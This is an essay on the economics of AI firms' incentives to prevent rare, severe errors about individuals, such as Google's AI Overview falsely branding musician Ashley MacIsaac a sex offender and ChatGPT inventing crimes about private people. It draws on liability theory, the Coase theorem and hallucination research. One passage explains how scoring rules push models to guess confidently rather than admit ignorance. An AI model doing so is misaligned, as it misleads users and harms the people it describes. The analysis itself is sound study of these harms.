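# Economic incentives for AI firms to fix rare harms concentrated on individuals

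## Severe errors that strike few people

AI systems summarize people's lives, match names to records and decide whose accounts break a platform's rules. Occasionally one makes an error that ruins a person's reputation, credit or livelihood but costs the firm behind the system almost nothing. Whether a profit-seeking firm will spend enough on preventing and correcting such errors depends on how much of the damage the firm itself bears, through lawsuits, lost reputation, insurance premiums or complaints. In December 2025, for example, Google's search engine falsely described Ashley MacIsaac, a Juno Award-winning fiddler from Cape Breton, Nova Scotia, as a convicted sex offender.

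MacIsaac had offered to headline a concert on 19 December for the Sipekne'katik First Nation, an Indigenous community north of Halifax, but the council cancelled it. According to MacIsaac in Mixmag's *Canadian artist's gig cancelled after AI wrongly identifies him*, the chief wrote that the community could not have him there "due to your past criminal convictions". He had no such convictions. People in the community had seen an AI Overview about him, a short answer that Google's software composes from web pages and places above the ordinary search results. According to Global News' *N.S. fiddler Ashley MacIssac says AI content may have defamed him*, the overview placed him on the national sex offender registry and gave him convictions for luring over the internet, sexual assault, an attempted assault on a minor and an assault on a woman.

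In *AI misinformation leads to ‘mistaken identity,’ concert cancellation for Cape Breton fiddler*, Godin reported that MacIsaac traced the crimes in the summary to online articles about a Newfoundland man with the same surname. Google had described this sort of failure a year and a half earlier, in its May 2024 post *AI Overviews*. It said the feature works from top search results and so seldom invents things outright, but goes wrong when it misreads a query, misreads the wording of a web page or finds too little good material. The MacIsaac summary looks like a misreading of the articles about the other man.

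The First Nation publicly apologised and said it regretted the harm to his "reputation and livelihood". MacIsaac put off rescheduling because he doubted that a correction could spread in a week as far as the false claim had. He also speculated that the same summary might have caused an earlier concert in Mexico to be cancelled. A Google spokesperson said that AI Overviews change frequently and that the company uses such mistakes to improve its systems. By then the false claims no longer appeared in the overview.

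At first MacIsaac said he could not afford a lawsuit that might take years. He then received offers of legal help from around the world, he told the National Post (*Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup*, 2026), and he hired the first lawyer who had called. In February 2026 he filed a claim for 1.5 million Canadian dollars in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice. In it he blamed the overview's "defective design" and complained that Google had never contacted him, apologised or made a full retraction, as 650 CKOM reported.

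MacIsaac ended the suit by filing a notice of discontinuance in July, Canada's public broadcaster reported on 18 August in *Musician Ashley MacIsaac ends lawsuit over Google AI summary falsely labelling him* (CBC, 2026). *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (Ridder, 2026) dates the notice to 29 July and reports that it included no reason, which is standard for such notices. Neither MacIsaac nor Google answered questions, and no court had tested any of the claims.

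A notice like this could follow a private settlement, a plaintiff running out of money or patience, or a lawyer's second thoughts about the odds of winning. Outsiders therefore cannot say what the error cost Google, and the case does not prove that Google paid nothing. MacIsaac lost the concert before he knew that the summary existed, and the false text had disappeared from the overview before he sued.

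### Measuring a rare concentrated harm

A rare concentrated harm affects a very small share of people, but affects each of them severely. Distinguishing such harms from others requires measuring how often the error occurs, how much each affected person loses, and how few people bear the total loss.

A tiny error rate at a very large scale still produces many cases. In the same May 2024 post, Google said violations of its content policies occurred in fewer than one in every 7 million distinct queries that produced an AI Overview. That figure gives only a sense of scale, because it covers harmful or obscene text in general, dates from the feature's first weeks in the United States, and does not separate out false statements about people. Google now counts over five trillion searches a year, and AI Overviews has more than 2.5 billion monthly users, according to Google's *New opportunities, control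 and insights for website owners*. If one search in ten returned an overview and one overview in 7 million broke the rules, there would be about 70,000 bad overviews a year. This estimate is crude because Google counted distinct queries and people repeat the popular ones, but it shows how a firm can truthfully call an error extremely rare while thousands of people run into it.

Severity means the loss to each affected person, and the MacIsaac case shows how poorly the public record captures it. The 1.5 million dollars does not measure his loss, because it included aggravated and punitive damages, and punitive damages exist to punish the defendant. News reports do not give the fee for the lost concert, if there was one. Other losses have no market price. MacIsaac told reporters that he had felt afraid on stage some days after he learned of the summary, and that he might have been jailed if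 it had surfaced while he was crossing a border. A name search can lead to worse harm even without AI. *Google sued by Canada’s privacy watchdog over ‘right to be forgotten’* (Karadeglija, 2026) described a person who blamed articles about a dropped criminal charge for social stigma, lost job opportunities and a physical assault.

The third measure is concentration. Suppose one system with a million users makes an error that costs each of them one dollar, and another with the same number of users makes an error that costs ten people 100,000 dollars each and everyone else nothing. Both errors cost a million dollars in total, an average of one dollar per user. A firm that watches averages, such as mean satisfaction, overall accuracy, or complaints per thousand users, could fail to notice that the second system had done anything unusual.

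The rarity of an error also doesn't determine how many people it harms. In an outage that happens once in ten years, every user may lose an hour. A false overview may be rare among all the overviews that Google shows but appear repeatedly to people who search for one particular name, so that a single person bears all the harm.

### Harms of other kinds

Most AI errors are small and affect the people who asked the question. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a test that the AI company Oumi ran for the New York Times on 4,326 Google searches. AI Overviews answered correctly 85 percent of the time in October 2025 and 91 percent in February 2026. One wrong answer dated the opening of the Bob Marley Museum to 1987 instead of 1986. Google objected that the question set contains mistakes and does not resemble what people search for. The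 objection has some merit, because the set's makers kept questions that at least one AI model had failed. But even if the true error rate were far below 9 percent, errors like this would still be common.

A provider has a commercial reason to reduce errors such as a wrong year, because the person who gets the wrong answer also decides whether to search there again, and enough disappointed searchers would hurt the business. Some searchers never notice the error, which weakens this incentive. Tests of average accuracy work well for such errors but are nearly useless for a case like MacIsaac's. If an error like that turned up once in 7 million searches, a sample of 4,326 would have about a 1 in 1,600 chance of containing one.

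Catastrophic risk resembles rare concentrated harm only in its rarity. An AI system that helped to bring down a power grid or spread a disease would injure many people at once, and the damage might exceed everything the provider owned. A firm cannot lose more than all its assets, so it has little reason to care about damage beyond that point. That limit cannot explain why Google might do too little about errors like the one in MacIsaac's case, because Google could pay 1.5 million dollars many times over.

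In deliberate misuse, someone intends the harm. If a person has a chatbot write a false accusation against a colleague and then posts it, a court or an employer can go after that person. Nobody at Google or in Sipekne'katik wished MacIsaac ill, which leaves the provider as the party best placed to prevent the error. Distinguishing misuse from error can take some work. When AI Overviews drew public ridicule in May 2024, Google reported that a very large number of the circulating screenshots were fake. A provider that receives a complaint may first have to find out whether its system produced the text.

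### Three kinds of error

Three kinds of error matter here. A false statement about a person is something untrue that the system writes and shows to someone else. MacIsaac's overview is an example, and other people have sued AI providers over similar statements. A false match occurs when a system treats two people's records as one person's, so that a stranger's debt appears in someone's credit file or a stranger's conviction in their background check. A false accusation of breaking rules occurs when a system wrongly decides that someone has committed fraud, sent spam or posted forbidden material, and the firm acts on that decision, for instance by closing their account.

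One incident can involve more than one of these. Google's software apparently made a false match based on a surname and a region, then used it to write a false statement. The incident counts here as a false statement because the community read and acted on the sentence at the top of the search page. The false match still matters for prevention, because checking that the articles and the query referred to the same man might have stopped this error. That check would not stop a claim that a model had made up from scratch.

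The three also differ in who holds the proof. Court records can show that a man has no convictions, and a date of birth will often distinguish two people who share a name. Someone accused of breaking a platform's rules is usually worse off, because the firm that made the accusation holds the evidence and may not say which rule the person allegedly broke.

### Who could fix the error and who pays for it

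These errors involve up to four parties. The provider is the firm that builds or runs the AI system and could fix the error. Often a second business deploys the system, as when a landlord buys software that screens tenants. The user reads or relies on the output. The affected person is harmed by the error and may be a user, a customer or a stranger to the firm. In MacIsaac's case, Google was both provider and deploying business, the users were the people in Sipekne'katik who read the overview, and MacIsaac was the affected person.

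An externality is a cost that falls on someone other than the party whose decision caused it. In the textbook example, a factory's smoke dirties the neighbours' washing. The owner decides how much to spend on filters, and the neighbours pay for the laundry. Google likewise decides how much checking an overview gets before it calls a living person a criminal, but MacIsaac lost the concert, and the First Nation lost its headliner and had to apologise publicly. An externality can arise without malice or carelessness, and it shrinks as the firm has to bear more of the cost. Howard Winkler, a defamation lawyer with no part in the case, made a similar point when he told the National Post that compensating the people it harms should be "a cost of doing business" for Google.

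A firm's incentive to fix a rare error depends heavily on whether the person harmed is a customer, because an unhappy customer can leave and take some revenue along, even if nobody sues. MacIsaac had no such leverage. He told the National Post that he uses AI himself, but giving up Google would not have helped him, because the damage came from other people's searches. Classifications of AI incidents can obscure this distinction. *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation*, a machine-written entry in an incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), lists the affected party under "Consumers", although MacIsaac was harmed as the subject of the search and the consumers were the people who believed the false result.

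The tools for reporting an error are also aimed at the searcher. Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, a help page, warns that the overviews "can and will make mistakes" and invites searchers to press a thumbs-down button and describe the problem. The people in Sipekne'katik thought the summary was true, so they had no reason to press it. MacIsaac could report the error only after he learned that the summary existed. Searchers can also choose a filter that shows only links, but the person they are searching for cannot switch off the summary in other people's results.

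A firm may neglect a severe error even when it harms a customer. Someone whose account was wrongly closed cannot pressure the firm by threatening to leave, because the firm has already ended the relationship. A rejected rental applicant may never have dealt with the company that wrote the screening software, or even know its name. The landlord does pay that company, but will seldom find out that the software rejected a good tenant.

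MacIsaac's fame gave him an advantage that most affected people lack. He said he sued partly for people without his public profile, for "Joe Smith or whoever else". Newspapers across Canada had reported the mix-up, and by May 2026 a Google search for the other man's crimes returned a warning that they had been wrongly linked to the musician. The software had presumably picked that up from the coverage, which an unknown person would not have received.

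## When a firm spends too little on preventing an error

Every safeguard against false claims costs something. Checking whether several news articles concern the same man, for example, takes computing power and engineers' time. Even a provider that cared about strangers' losses as much as its own would therefore leave some errors in place. A firm underinvests only when it leaves out a fix that would cost less than the harm it would prevent. To tell whether a firm underinvests, one has to compare the cost of a fix with the harm it would prevent, and then with the money it would save the firm.

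### Two decision rules

Suppose a system gives N answers a year, and each answer has a probability p of seriously harming someone. The expected number of harms is N·p. A root-cause fix, a change to the system that prevents a whole class of error, would cost C a year and prevent a share e of those harms. If each affected person loses H, the fix is worth making for society when

C < e·N·p·H.

The firm itself does not lose H. Let q be the chance that a harm leads to a payment, by judgment or settlement, and let L be what the firm then pays, including its legal costs. The product q·L is the firm's expected liability for each harm. Let r be the business that the firm loses and the cost of handling the matter, again for each harm. The fix pays the firm only when

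C < e·N·p·(q·L + r).

Both rules contain e·N·p, the number of harms prevented, so they differ only in the cost per harm. If q·L + r equals H, the firm will make exactly the fixes society would want. If q·L + r is less than H, the firm will skip every fix whose cost falls between the two thresholds. If it is greater than H, as can happen when a jury adds punitive damages or a newspaper turns one error into a scandal, the firm will spend too much.

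Making an error ten times rarer divides both thresholds by ten, so rarity alone does not create the gap. Rarity does make prevention less worthwhile for everybody, because a fix often costs about the same whether it spares a thousand people or one.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A firm's AI system gives a billion answers a year and causes one serious harm per ten million answers, so it harms 100 people a year. Each of them loses $200,000. The firm pays in 2 percent of cases, at $300,000 a case including legal costs. Each of the 100 harms also costs it $1,000 in lost business and handling. A proposed fix would prevent 80 percent of the harms.

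The fix would spare 80 people $200,000 each, a benefit to society of $16 million. Each harm costs the firm $7,000 (2 percent of $300,000, plus $1,000), so preventing all 80 saves it $560,000. If the fix costs $5 million, the firm will not make it, and people will lose $11 million more than the fix would have cost. Because the firm bears only 3.5 percent of the harm, it will spend at most 3.5 percent of what a fix is worth to society.

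If the same fix cost $30 million, nobody should make it. The firm would not be underinvesting if it left the error uncorrected, even though 100 people a year would suffer from it. An uncorrected error, even a terrible one, does not prove underinvestment. To show that Google spent too little on preventing errors like the one about MacIsaac, a critic would need to know what prevention would have cost, which depends on the engineering.

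By the same reasoning, the efficient level of error is usually above zero. Suppose the provider makes the $5 million fix, which leaves 20 harms a year. A second fix would prevent half of those, sparing people $2 million in losses, but it would cost $3 million. If nothing cheaper is available, 20 harms a year is the efficient level. Twenty people still lose $200,000 each. Whether the provider owes them compensation is a separate question, and someone could consistently hold that it does and that it should not buy the second fix.

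In society's rule, H slightly understates the gain from a fix, because a fix also saves the lawyers' time that a lawsuit would use. Compensation itself isn't part of the gain, since it only moves money from the firm to the affected person. In the example, adding everything the firm pays would raise the $16 million to $16.56 million at most. The cost C can leave out larger sums. A provider could prevent nearly all false accusations by having its system refuse to discuss anyone's criminal record, but searchers would then lose true answers that they had good reason to want, and C should include that loss.

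### The argument in full

The case for expecting underinvestment in rare concentrated harms runs as follows.

1. A profit-seeking firm makes a fix only if the fix saves the firm more than it costs.
2. Each harm prevented saves the firm q·L + r.
3. For rare concentrated harms, q·L + r is far smaller than H.
4. The people at risk cannot make up the difference by paying the firm for the fix.
5. Some fixes cost more than they would save the firm but less than the harm they would prevent.

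It follows that the firm leaves undone some fixes that are worth making, which is underinvestment.

The logic is sound, so any disagreement must be about the premises. The claim about profit is a simplification, since an engineer may fix an error out of conscience and a regulator may order a fix that loses money. The size of q·L + r and the cost of fixes are matters of fact that can differ between a search engine and a credit bureau. A firm doesn't spend too little if every fix is either so cheap that the firm will make it anyway or so ruinously expensive that the firm is right not to.

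### From a sunken barge to a theory of care

A well-known early version of society's rule appears in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a decision of the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit. In January 1944 a barge called the Anna C broke loose from a Manhattan pier and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it. The barge sank with its cargo of flour. Its attendant had been away for 21 hours. If he had been aboard to notice the leak, two nearby tugs with pumps could have kept the barge afloat. The court had to decide whether the owner was careless to leave the barge unattended.

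Judge Learned Hand answered that an owner who omits a precaution is liable if the burden of taking it (B) is less than the probability that the barge breaks away (P) times the gravity of the injury if it does (L). Hand thought that the attendant did not have to live on the barge, but that in a crowded wartime harbour the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours. The owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

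Hand's B is the C of the first rule, and his P times L corresponds to e·N·p·H. His L is the injury itself, whereas L here is the firm's payment. The match is loose because economists have since reworked his test. Feldman and Kim, in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, argue that the test Hand applied differs somewhat from the one modern theorists use under his name.

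Hand's formula gives a court a standard for judging an owner after an accident. Whether it changes what owners do beforehand depends on what they expect to pay, which is a subject of the economic theory of accidents. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) models an injurer who spends x on care to lower the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. The socially best level of spending, x*, minimizes the total x + p(x)h. Each further dollar of care prevents less harm than the last, so x* is the level at which another dollar would prevent exactly one dollar of expected harm.

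The two main kinds of liability both lead an injurer to choose x*. Under strict liability, the injurer pays h after every accident it causes, however careful it was, so its costs equal society's. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less than due care. If courts set due care at x*, the injurer will spend exactly that much, because spending less would make it liable for the harm and spending more would gain it nothing. Strict liability compensates the victims of the accidents that still happen, but a negligence rule that works perfectly does not.

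These results hold only if the injurer pays whenever it should. Shavell notes that injurers sometimes escape liability because nobody can identify them as the source of the harm or because litigation costs deter the victim from suing. If an injurer pays with probability q, damages must rise from the harm, h, to h/q to restore its incentive. In the invented example, a $200,000 harm and a 2 percent chance of paying mean that each successful claimant would have to receive about $10 million, which would look absurd to anyone who saw only that claimant's loss.

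A negligence rule can strengthen the incentive, since a careful firm is not liable even for the accidents that still happen. Suppose courts never err and nobody sues a careful provider. The $5 million fix would then also spare the provider from paying for the remaining 20 harms, raising its saving from $560,000 to $680,000. At q = 2 percent, the stronger incentive makes almost no difference.

### Customers, marginal customers and strangers

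A firm has a second reason to take care when accidents happen to its own customers, who will pay less for a product they think is dangerous. In Shavell's analysis, if customers can observe each firm's risk, they count the expected loss as part of the price and buy from the firm with the lowest total. Firms then choose the right level of care even without liability.

Suppose the billion answers in the example go to ten million customers, and only customers suffer the harms. Each customer then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing $200,000 in a year, an expected loss of $2. The fix would be worth $1.60 to each customer and would cost the provider 50 cents per customer, so the provider could make the fix, raise its annual price by a dollar, and leave both itself and its customers better off.

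That would require customers to know how often a particular provider's system ruins someone, and a chance of one in 100,000 is too small to learn from experience. Shavell's next case fits better, because in it customers know the average risk across the industry but not the risk of any one firm. In that case, customers could not tell which firms were safer, so a firm that spent more on care could not charge more, and without liability no firm would spend anything on care.

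In *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975), Michael Spence showed that a firm with market power that charges everyone the same price can choose the wrong level of quality even when its customers are well informed. The firm can raise its price only by what its marginal customer, the one closest to leaving, will pay for an improvement, but society's gain depends on what the improvement is worth to the average customer. For a given number of customers, the firm therefore supplies too little quality if the marginal customer values it less than the average customer does, and too much if the marginal customer values it more.

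For errors about people, firms seem more likely to spend too little than too much. The average customer in the example values the fix at $1.60. But the marginal customer might be a student who uses the system for homework, has no professional reputation to lose, and would pay only 10 cents. The provider could then collect $1 million from ten million customers, which does not cover a $5 million fix. In another market, the customers closest to leaving might be the most cautious ones, and the provider would then tend to spend too much.

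A stranger such as MacIsaac is not part of the demand for the product, so however much he would have valued the fix, that would not have allowed the firm to raise its price.

### Why a stranger cannot buy the fix

In principle, strangers could pay the provider to make the system safer. *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) began with a factory whose smoke hurts its neighbours, and questioned the usual conclusion that the law should make the owner pay. Others later turned Coase's argument into the "Coase theorem". In Medema's (2020) version, if people are rational and transacting costs nothing, resources end up in efficient use regardless of how the law first distributes the rights over them. For example, if the smoke does more damage than a filter costs, the neighbours can buy the owner a filter.

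In the example, the people whom the fix would spare would gain $16 million from a change that costs $5 million. They could pay the provider $6 million to make it and still gain $10 million. But nobody knows who they are before the errors happen. If the system might write about any of 300 million people, the fix is worth about 5 cents to each of them. Finding one of them and agreeing on terms would cost far more.

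Each person would also have a reason to let the others pay, because a root-cause fix protects everyone, including those who don't contribute. Reversing the legal right, so that a provider needed permission from everyone it might describe, would not help, because the provider would have to negotiate with 300 million people, any of whom could hold out for more money. There is also something perverse about paying a firm to stop defaming people, since the firm with the worst system could demand the most.

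After an error has happened, the affected person is known and has a lot at stake, but it is too late to pay the firm to prevent it. The two can bargain only over compensation and a case-by-case fix, which corrects the reported error but leaves its cause in place.

Coase thought that bargaining often has a cost. In a passage quoted by Schlag (2013) in *Coase Minus the Coase Theorem*, he explained that he discussed law in his article because, once transactions have a cost, the law largely determines how well the economy works. The cost of bargaining between a provider and a stranger is prohibitive, so it matters a great deal whether the stranger has a claim that someone will actually enforce.

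### Which errors show up in usage data

A provider can respond only to errors it knows about. Suppose two errors in a service with 200 million users each do $20 million of harm. One costs 20 million users $1 each, and the other costs 100 people $200,000 each.

Online firms often test a change by giving it to a random group of users and comparing them with a group that doesn't get it. Suppose each group has two million people. If the change removes the one-dollar error, it spares about 200,000 people in the test group. If one in fifty of them would otherwise have stopped using the service, the test group keeps 4,000 users that the comparison group loses. Even if 100,000 people in each group leave for unrelated reasons, chance makes that number vary by only about 300, so the firm can easily detect the improvement.

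If all 100 people affected by the other error are users, a change that removes it would spare, on average, one person in the test group. Nobody could detect one fewer departure. If the affected people don't use the service, there would not be even that difference. An engineer who relied on such tests would conclude that the fix had done nothing, and might drop it if it slowed the system down.

The comparison depends on users noticing that they have lost a dollar. Complaints may instead push a firm to prevent large losses to individuals. Hardly anyone writes to a company over a dollar, but a person who has lost $200,000 may write repeatedly, hire a lawyer and call a newspaper.

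### Are concentrated losses easier to defend against?

A serious objection to the whole argument is that, in political economy, concentrated interests usually beat diffuse ones. Olson (2008) explains why in *collective action*. When many people would benefit from a common effort, each person gains whether or not they help, and no one person's effort can secure the result. Small groups can more easily get their members to contribute. By this reasoning, a provider would fear 100 people who each lost $200,000 more than 20 million people who each lost a dollar, and would neglect the diffuse harm.

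The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of the risks of general-purpose AI, likewise says that private firms have less reason to invest in safety when harms are "diffuse, delayed, or difficult to trace back to their source". MacIsaac's loss does not fit this description, because it was concentrated on one man, it came within days, and he learned the reason from a letter.

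The objection is right that concentrating losses raises q by making liability more likely. A person who has lost a dollar will not sue alone, so q is close to zero for that error unless a court lets millions of claims proceed together. A suit over a $200,000 loss is at least conceivable. But in the example, the $5 million fix pays for itself only if q exceeds about 20 percent, ten times the assumed value. The objection therefore holds only if roughly one affected person in five gets paid, or if bad publicity costs the firm enough to make up the difference.

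Olson's reasoning also supports the objection less than it first seems to. His small groups consist of people who share an interest and can work for it together, such as the few producers in an industry that wants a tariff. The 100 people harmed in a year are not such a group, because they do not know one another and each was harmed by a different false sentence. Each has a strong reason to seek money and a correction, but a root-cause fix mainly benefits people the system has not yet harmed. Those people are in the position of Olson's large group, since they are numerous and unidentified and each has only cents at stake.

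The *Safety Report*'s categories also overlap with concentrated harm. A loss can fall on one person and still be slow to appear or hard to trace, as with the concert in Mexico that MacIsaac may have lost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many harms from AI fall on third parties. Its example, intimate images made without the subject's consent, is a concentrated harm, and the psychological and social harm to the victim is not included in the cost of developing the product.

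When harm is concentrated on a few people, usage data puts less pressure on a firm to prevent it, but lawsuits put more. Rare concentrated harms are therefore not always the most neglected. A firm has the least reason to prevent the ones that are also hard to trace, too expensive to sue over, or suffered by people who aren't its customers.

### When several firms share the system

The analysis so far assumes that a single firm both builds the system and deals with the public. Often, though, a provider sells access to its model and other businesses deploy it. Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models one provider and several competing downstream firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. An accident might be the chatbot giving a customer unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking. The paper covers fairly low-impact errors, not catastrophes.

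The provider first decides how much safety training to do, measured in data points n. The firms then bargain with it, one by one, over access fees. Next each firm i can add safety training of its own, k, and finally the firms compete for customers. A firm's cost per unit of output is

a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β.

Here a is the cost that remains even with a perfectly trained model, and b is the penalty the firm suffers from imperfect training. The exponent β measures how quickly training reduces accidents. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, reflects that the provider's general data suit each firm's task less well than the firm's own data. In the main model, only the downstream firms bear the cost of accidents, through lost reputation or penalties. The provider cares about safety only because firms will pay more for access to a safer model.

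Tsoy finds that the provider may underinvest in safety training because the training benefits every downstream firm, while bargaining leaves the provider with only part of the gain. If the firms also train the model themselves and pay a subscription, the formulas imply that when ρ is one half and the provider has half the bargaining power, it will gather about a quarter of the safety data that would maximize the whole industry's profits. The firms would collectively pay for more, but each negotiates only its own fee.

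Downstream, competition generally has the opposite effect. A firm that reduces its accident costs can take business from its rivals, so each spends more on safety than would be best for their combined profits. The *Safety Report*, by contrast, warns that firms investing heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to faster rivals. Both claims can hold, because Tsoy's firms gain from safety by paying for their own accidents, while the *Safety Report* covers cases such as a developer that delays a release for more testing. Tsoy's result also compares safety spending only with the level that would maximize the firms' combined profits. Adding competitors can still lower the total amount of safety training, because thinner profits leave each firm less to gain from cutting its costs.

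Investment in safety depends on b, the share of the harm that the firm bears. When firms do their own training, the amount of safety data they acquire grows with b, and if β equals 1, it grows with the square root of b. In that case, a firm that bears 3.5 percent of the harm, as in the invented example, would acquire about 19 percent of the safety data it would want if it bore all of the harm, and accidents due to imperfect training would be about five times as common. If b were zero, neither the provider nor the firms would invest anything.

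Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out direct harm to consumers from accidents. This omission matters for one of the more surprising results, that strong competition can push downstream firms to spend more on safety than is best even for firms and consumers together. Including the harm, as an appendix does, usually strengthens the case for investment. It doesn't always, because safer models also lower costs and expand output, the harm grows with output, and some accidents happen however much training the model gets. The added harm could also represent losses to strangers, although Tsoy does not treat them separately.

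In another appendix, the provider is liable too. If the law only splits the existing liability between the provider and the firms, investment and profits stay the same, because the provider recovers its share through higher fees. Increasing the total liability encourages safety training by raising the penalty for accidents, but also discourages it by making the whole business less profitable. The first effect is larger if training can prevent most of the accidents.

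The result about splitting resembles the Coase theorem and holds for a similar reason. The provider and the travel agencies already have a contract, so they can shift a cost between them by changing a price. A person about whom the chatbot says something false has no contract with either. For that person, whether one of the firms has to pay matters more than which one the law holds responsible.

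## What it costs to correct a false answer about one person

Whether a firm underinvests depends on the cost of a fix, C, which depends on why the system made the error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who had never held a public role, asked OpenAI's ChatGPT who he was. According to the complaint that the Austrian privacy group noyb (2025) filed for him, the chatbot answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. Nobody had ever accused him of a crime, but he did have three sons, and the story was set in his home town, Trondheim. OpenAI answered his complaint with a template response.

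### Why models invent facts about little-known people

A language model starts as a base model, which learns from a huge body of text how probable different strings of words are. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) showed that a well-trained base model can be expected to produce plausible falsehoods, or hallucinations, even if its training text contains no errors.

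The proof uses a sorting test, in which someone mixes true statements with random false ones and accepts each statement to which the model gives more than a certain probability. The model's rate of false output when it writes is at least roughly twice its rate of mistakes on this test. A model makes few mistakes sorting well-spelled sentences from misspelled ones because spelling follows patterns, but learning a million people's birthdays doesn't help it guess another person's, because birthdays follow no pattern.

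For facts without a pattern, the error rate depends on how many appear in the training text only once. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species she saw only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20 percent. Facts that appear once in the training text likewise indicate how many other facts the text has missed. The bound, which holds with at least 99 percent probability, is

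error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here s is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question allows, and N is the number of examples. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's confidence departs from the frequencies in its training text, which is called miscalibration. For birthdays, m is 364. With a billion examples, the two middle terms come to about one percentage point, so if s is 20 percent, a well-calibrated base model will get at least 19 percent of birthdays wrong.

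Einstein's birthday appears many times in a large body of text, but an obscure person's may appear only in an obituary. Adam Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. When they asked three popular chatbots for the title of his dissertation, each invented a different one.

The theorem fits a birthday better than a murder conviction, because convictions follow a pattern. Almost nobody has been convicted of murder, so a model could learn to presume innocence. This is conjecture, but ChatGPT may have gone wrong about Holmen because texts that explain who a Norwegian person is are mostly about people in the news, and private citizens often get into the news through a tragedy.

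The bound on hallucination in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) also depends on conditions. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, notes that the bound becomes uninformative once the training text is large enough, unless one adds an assumption about probabilities. Both versions also require the model to be calibrated. Without that requirement, a model that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

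### Why tests reward a guess

The base model could learn to admit ignorance when developers train it further to make it useful, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests on which developers compete discourage this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a random guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, therefore scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular tests they reviewed graded this way, and the tenth gave at most partial credit for admitting uncertainty.

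A model trained to answer "I don't know" when uncertain would therefore score lower than an otherwise identical model that guessed. The developer might lose customers because of the lower score, whereas a false answer about Holmen costs it very little.

### True reports about the wrong person

Many systems now search the web before they answer, which reduces invention. But search can lead to what Forrester (2026), in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, calls entity conflation, a false match the system makes while composing an answer. For example, someone asks about a man by name, the search returns pages containing all or part of that name, and the model combines them into a single account. If one page lists a musician's awards and another lists the convictions of someone with the same name, the account can be false even if both pages are accurate.

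The system apparently confused MacIsaac with another man who had the same surname. Checking that each sentence had a source would not have caught the error, because the articles did describe a MacIsaac with those convictions. To tell the two men apart, the system would have had to compare their ages, first names, home towns and jobs, and short news reports often leave some of these out.

The theory of Kalai and colleagues does not cover ambiguous questions, because its definition of an error depends only on the question and the answer. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about cellphones. The same problem arises when two people share a name. More training text would not solve it, because the question doesn't show which person the user means.

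Chatbots are not the only cause of confusion between namesakes. David Mayer, a theatre professor in Manchester who died in 2023 aged 94, spent his last years dealing with problems that arose because a Chechen rebel had once used his name as an alias. According to The New York Times' *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*, the rebel was on a terror watch list, and the professor's family said the coincidence had disrupted his travel, frozen his payments and blocked his academic correspondence.

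### What a 97 percent score can hide

Repeating each question can reveal errors that an average hides. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, such as four similar pictures with objects to count. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try. Their average score fell to 85.8 percent when a model had to answer all four variants in a family correctly on all four tries.

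If mistakes were spread evenly across questions, a model that was right 97 percent of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61 percent of the time. The five models did better than that because their mistakes were concentrated on particular questions. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant had 78 failures in 108 tries, while the other three had 11 in total.

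If each question asks about a different person, a model with an average score of 97 percent might be wrong about everyone 3 percent of the time, or wrong about three people in every hundred all of the time. In the second case, everybody who looks up one of those three people reads something false.

About half of the lost consistency in the exam came from questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. Intermittent errors like these make complaints harder to check. If a false accusation appears in one answer out of 20, an engineer who repeats the question six times after a complaint has about a 74 percent chance of never seeing it, and might close the case. The exam does not measure how often models defame people, because it contains no questions about private individuals and misread images account for 73 percent of the wrong answers.

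### Blocking a name

The cheapest fix is a filter outside the model that cuts off the chatbot's reply if a listed name appears. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, may have been the first person listed. ChatGPT had falsely claimed that he went to prison for bribery, when in fact he had exposed others' misconduct. According to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024), he threatened to sue, gave OpenAI a 28-day deadline, and in April 2023 got the company to agree to filter out the false statements. By the middle of that year, ChatGPT broke off whenever his name came up.

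In late 2024 users found more such names. One was Jonathan Turley, an American law professor. ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment scandal about him and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. He told 404 Media, in *Not Just 'David Mayer'*, that he had not sued OpenAI and that it had never contacted him. Another was Guido Scorza, whose name OpenAI apparently blocked after he asked it to delete his data, according to Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names*. Mark Walters, who did sue OpenAI for defamation, was not on the list.

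A block stops ChatGPT from making any statement about the person, true or false. Turley told The New York Times that it was chilling to be falsely accused and then "effectively erased". The blocks didn't apply to the service that lets other businesses use OpenAI's models, so a product built on the same model could presumably have repeated the accusation.

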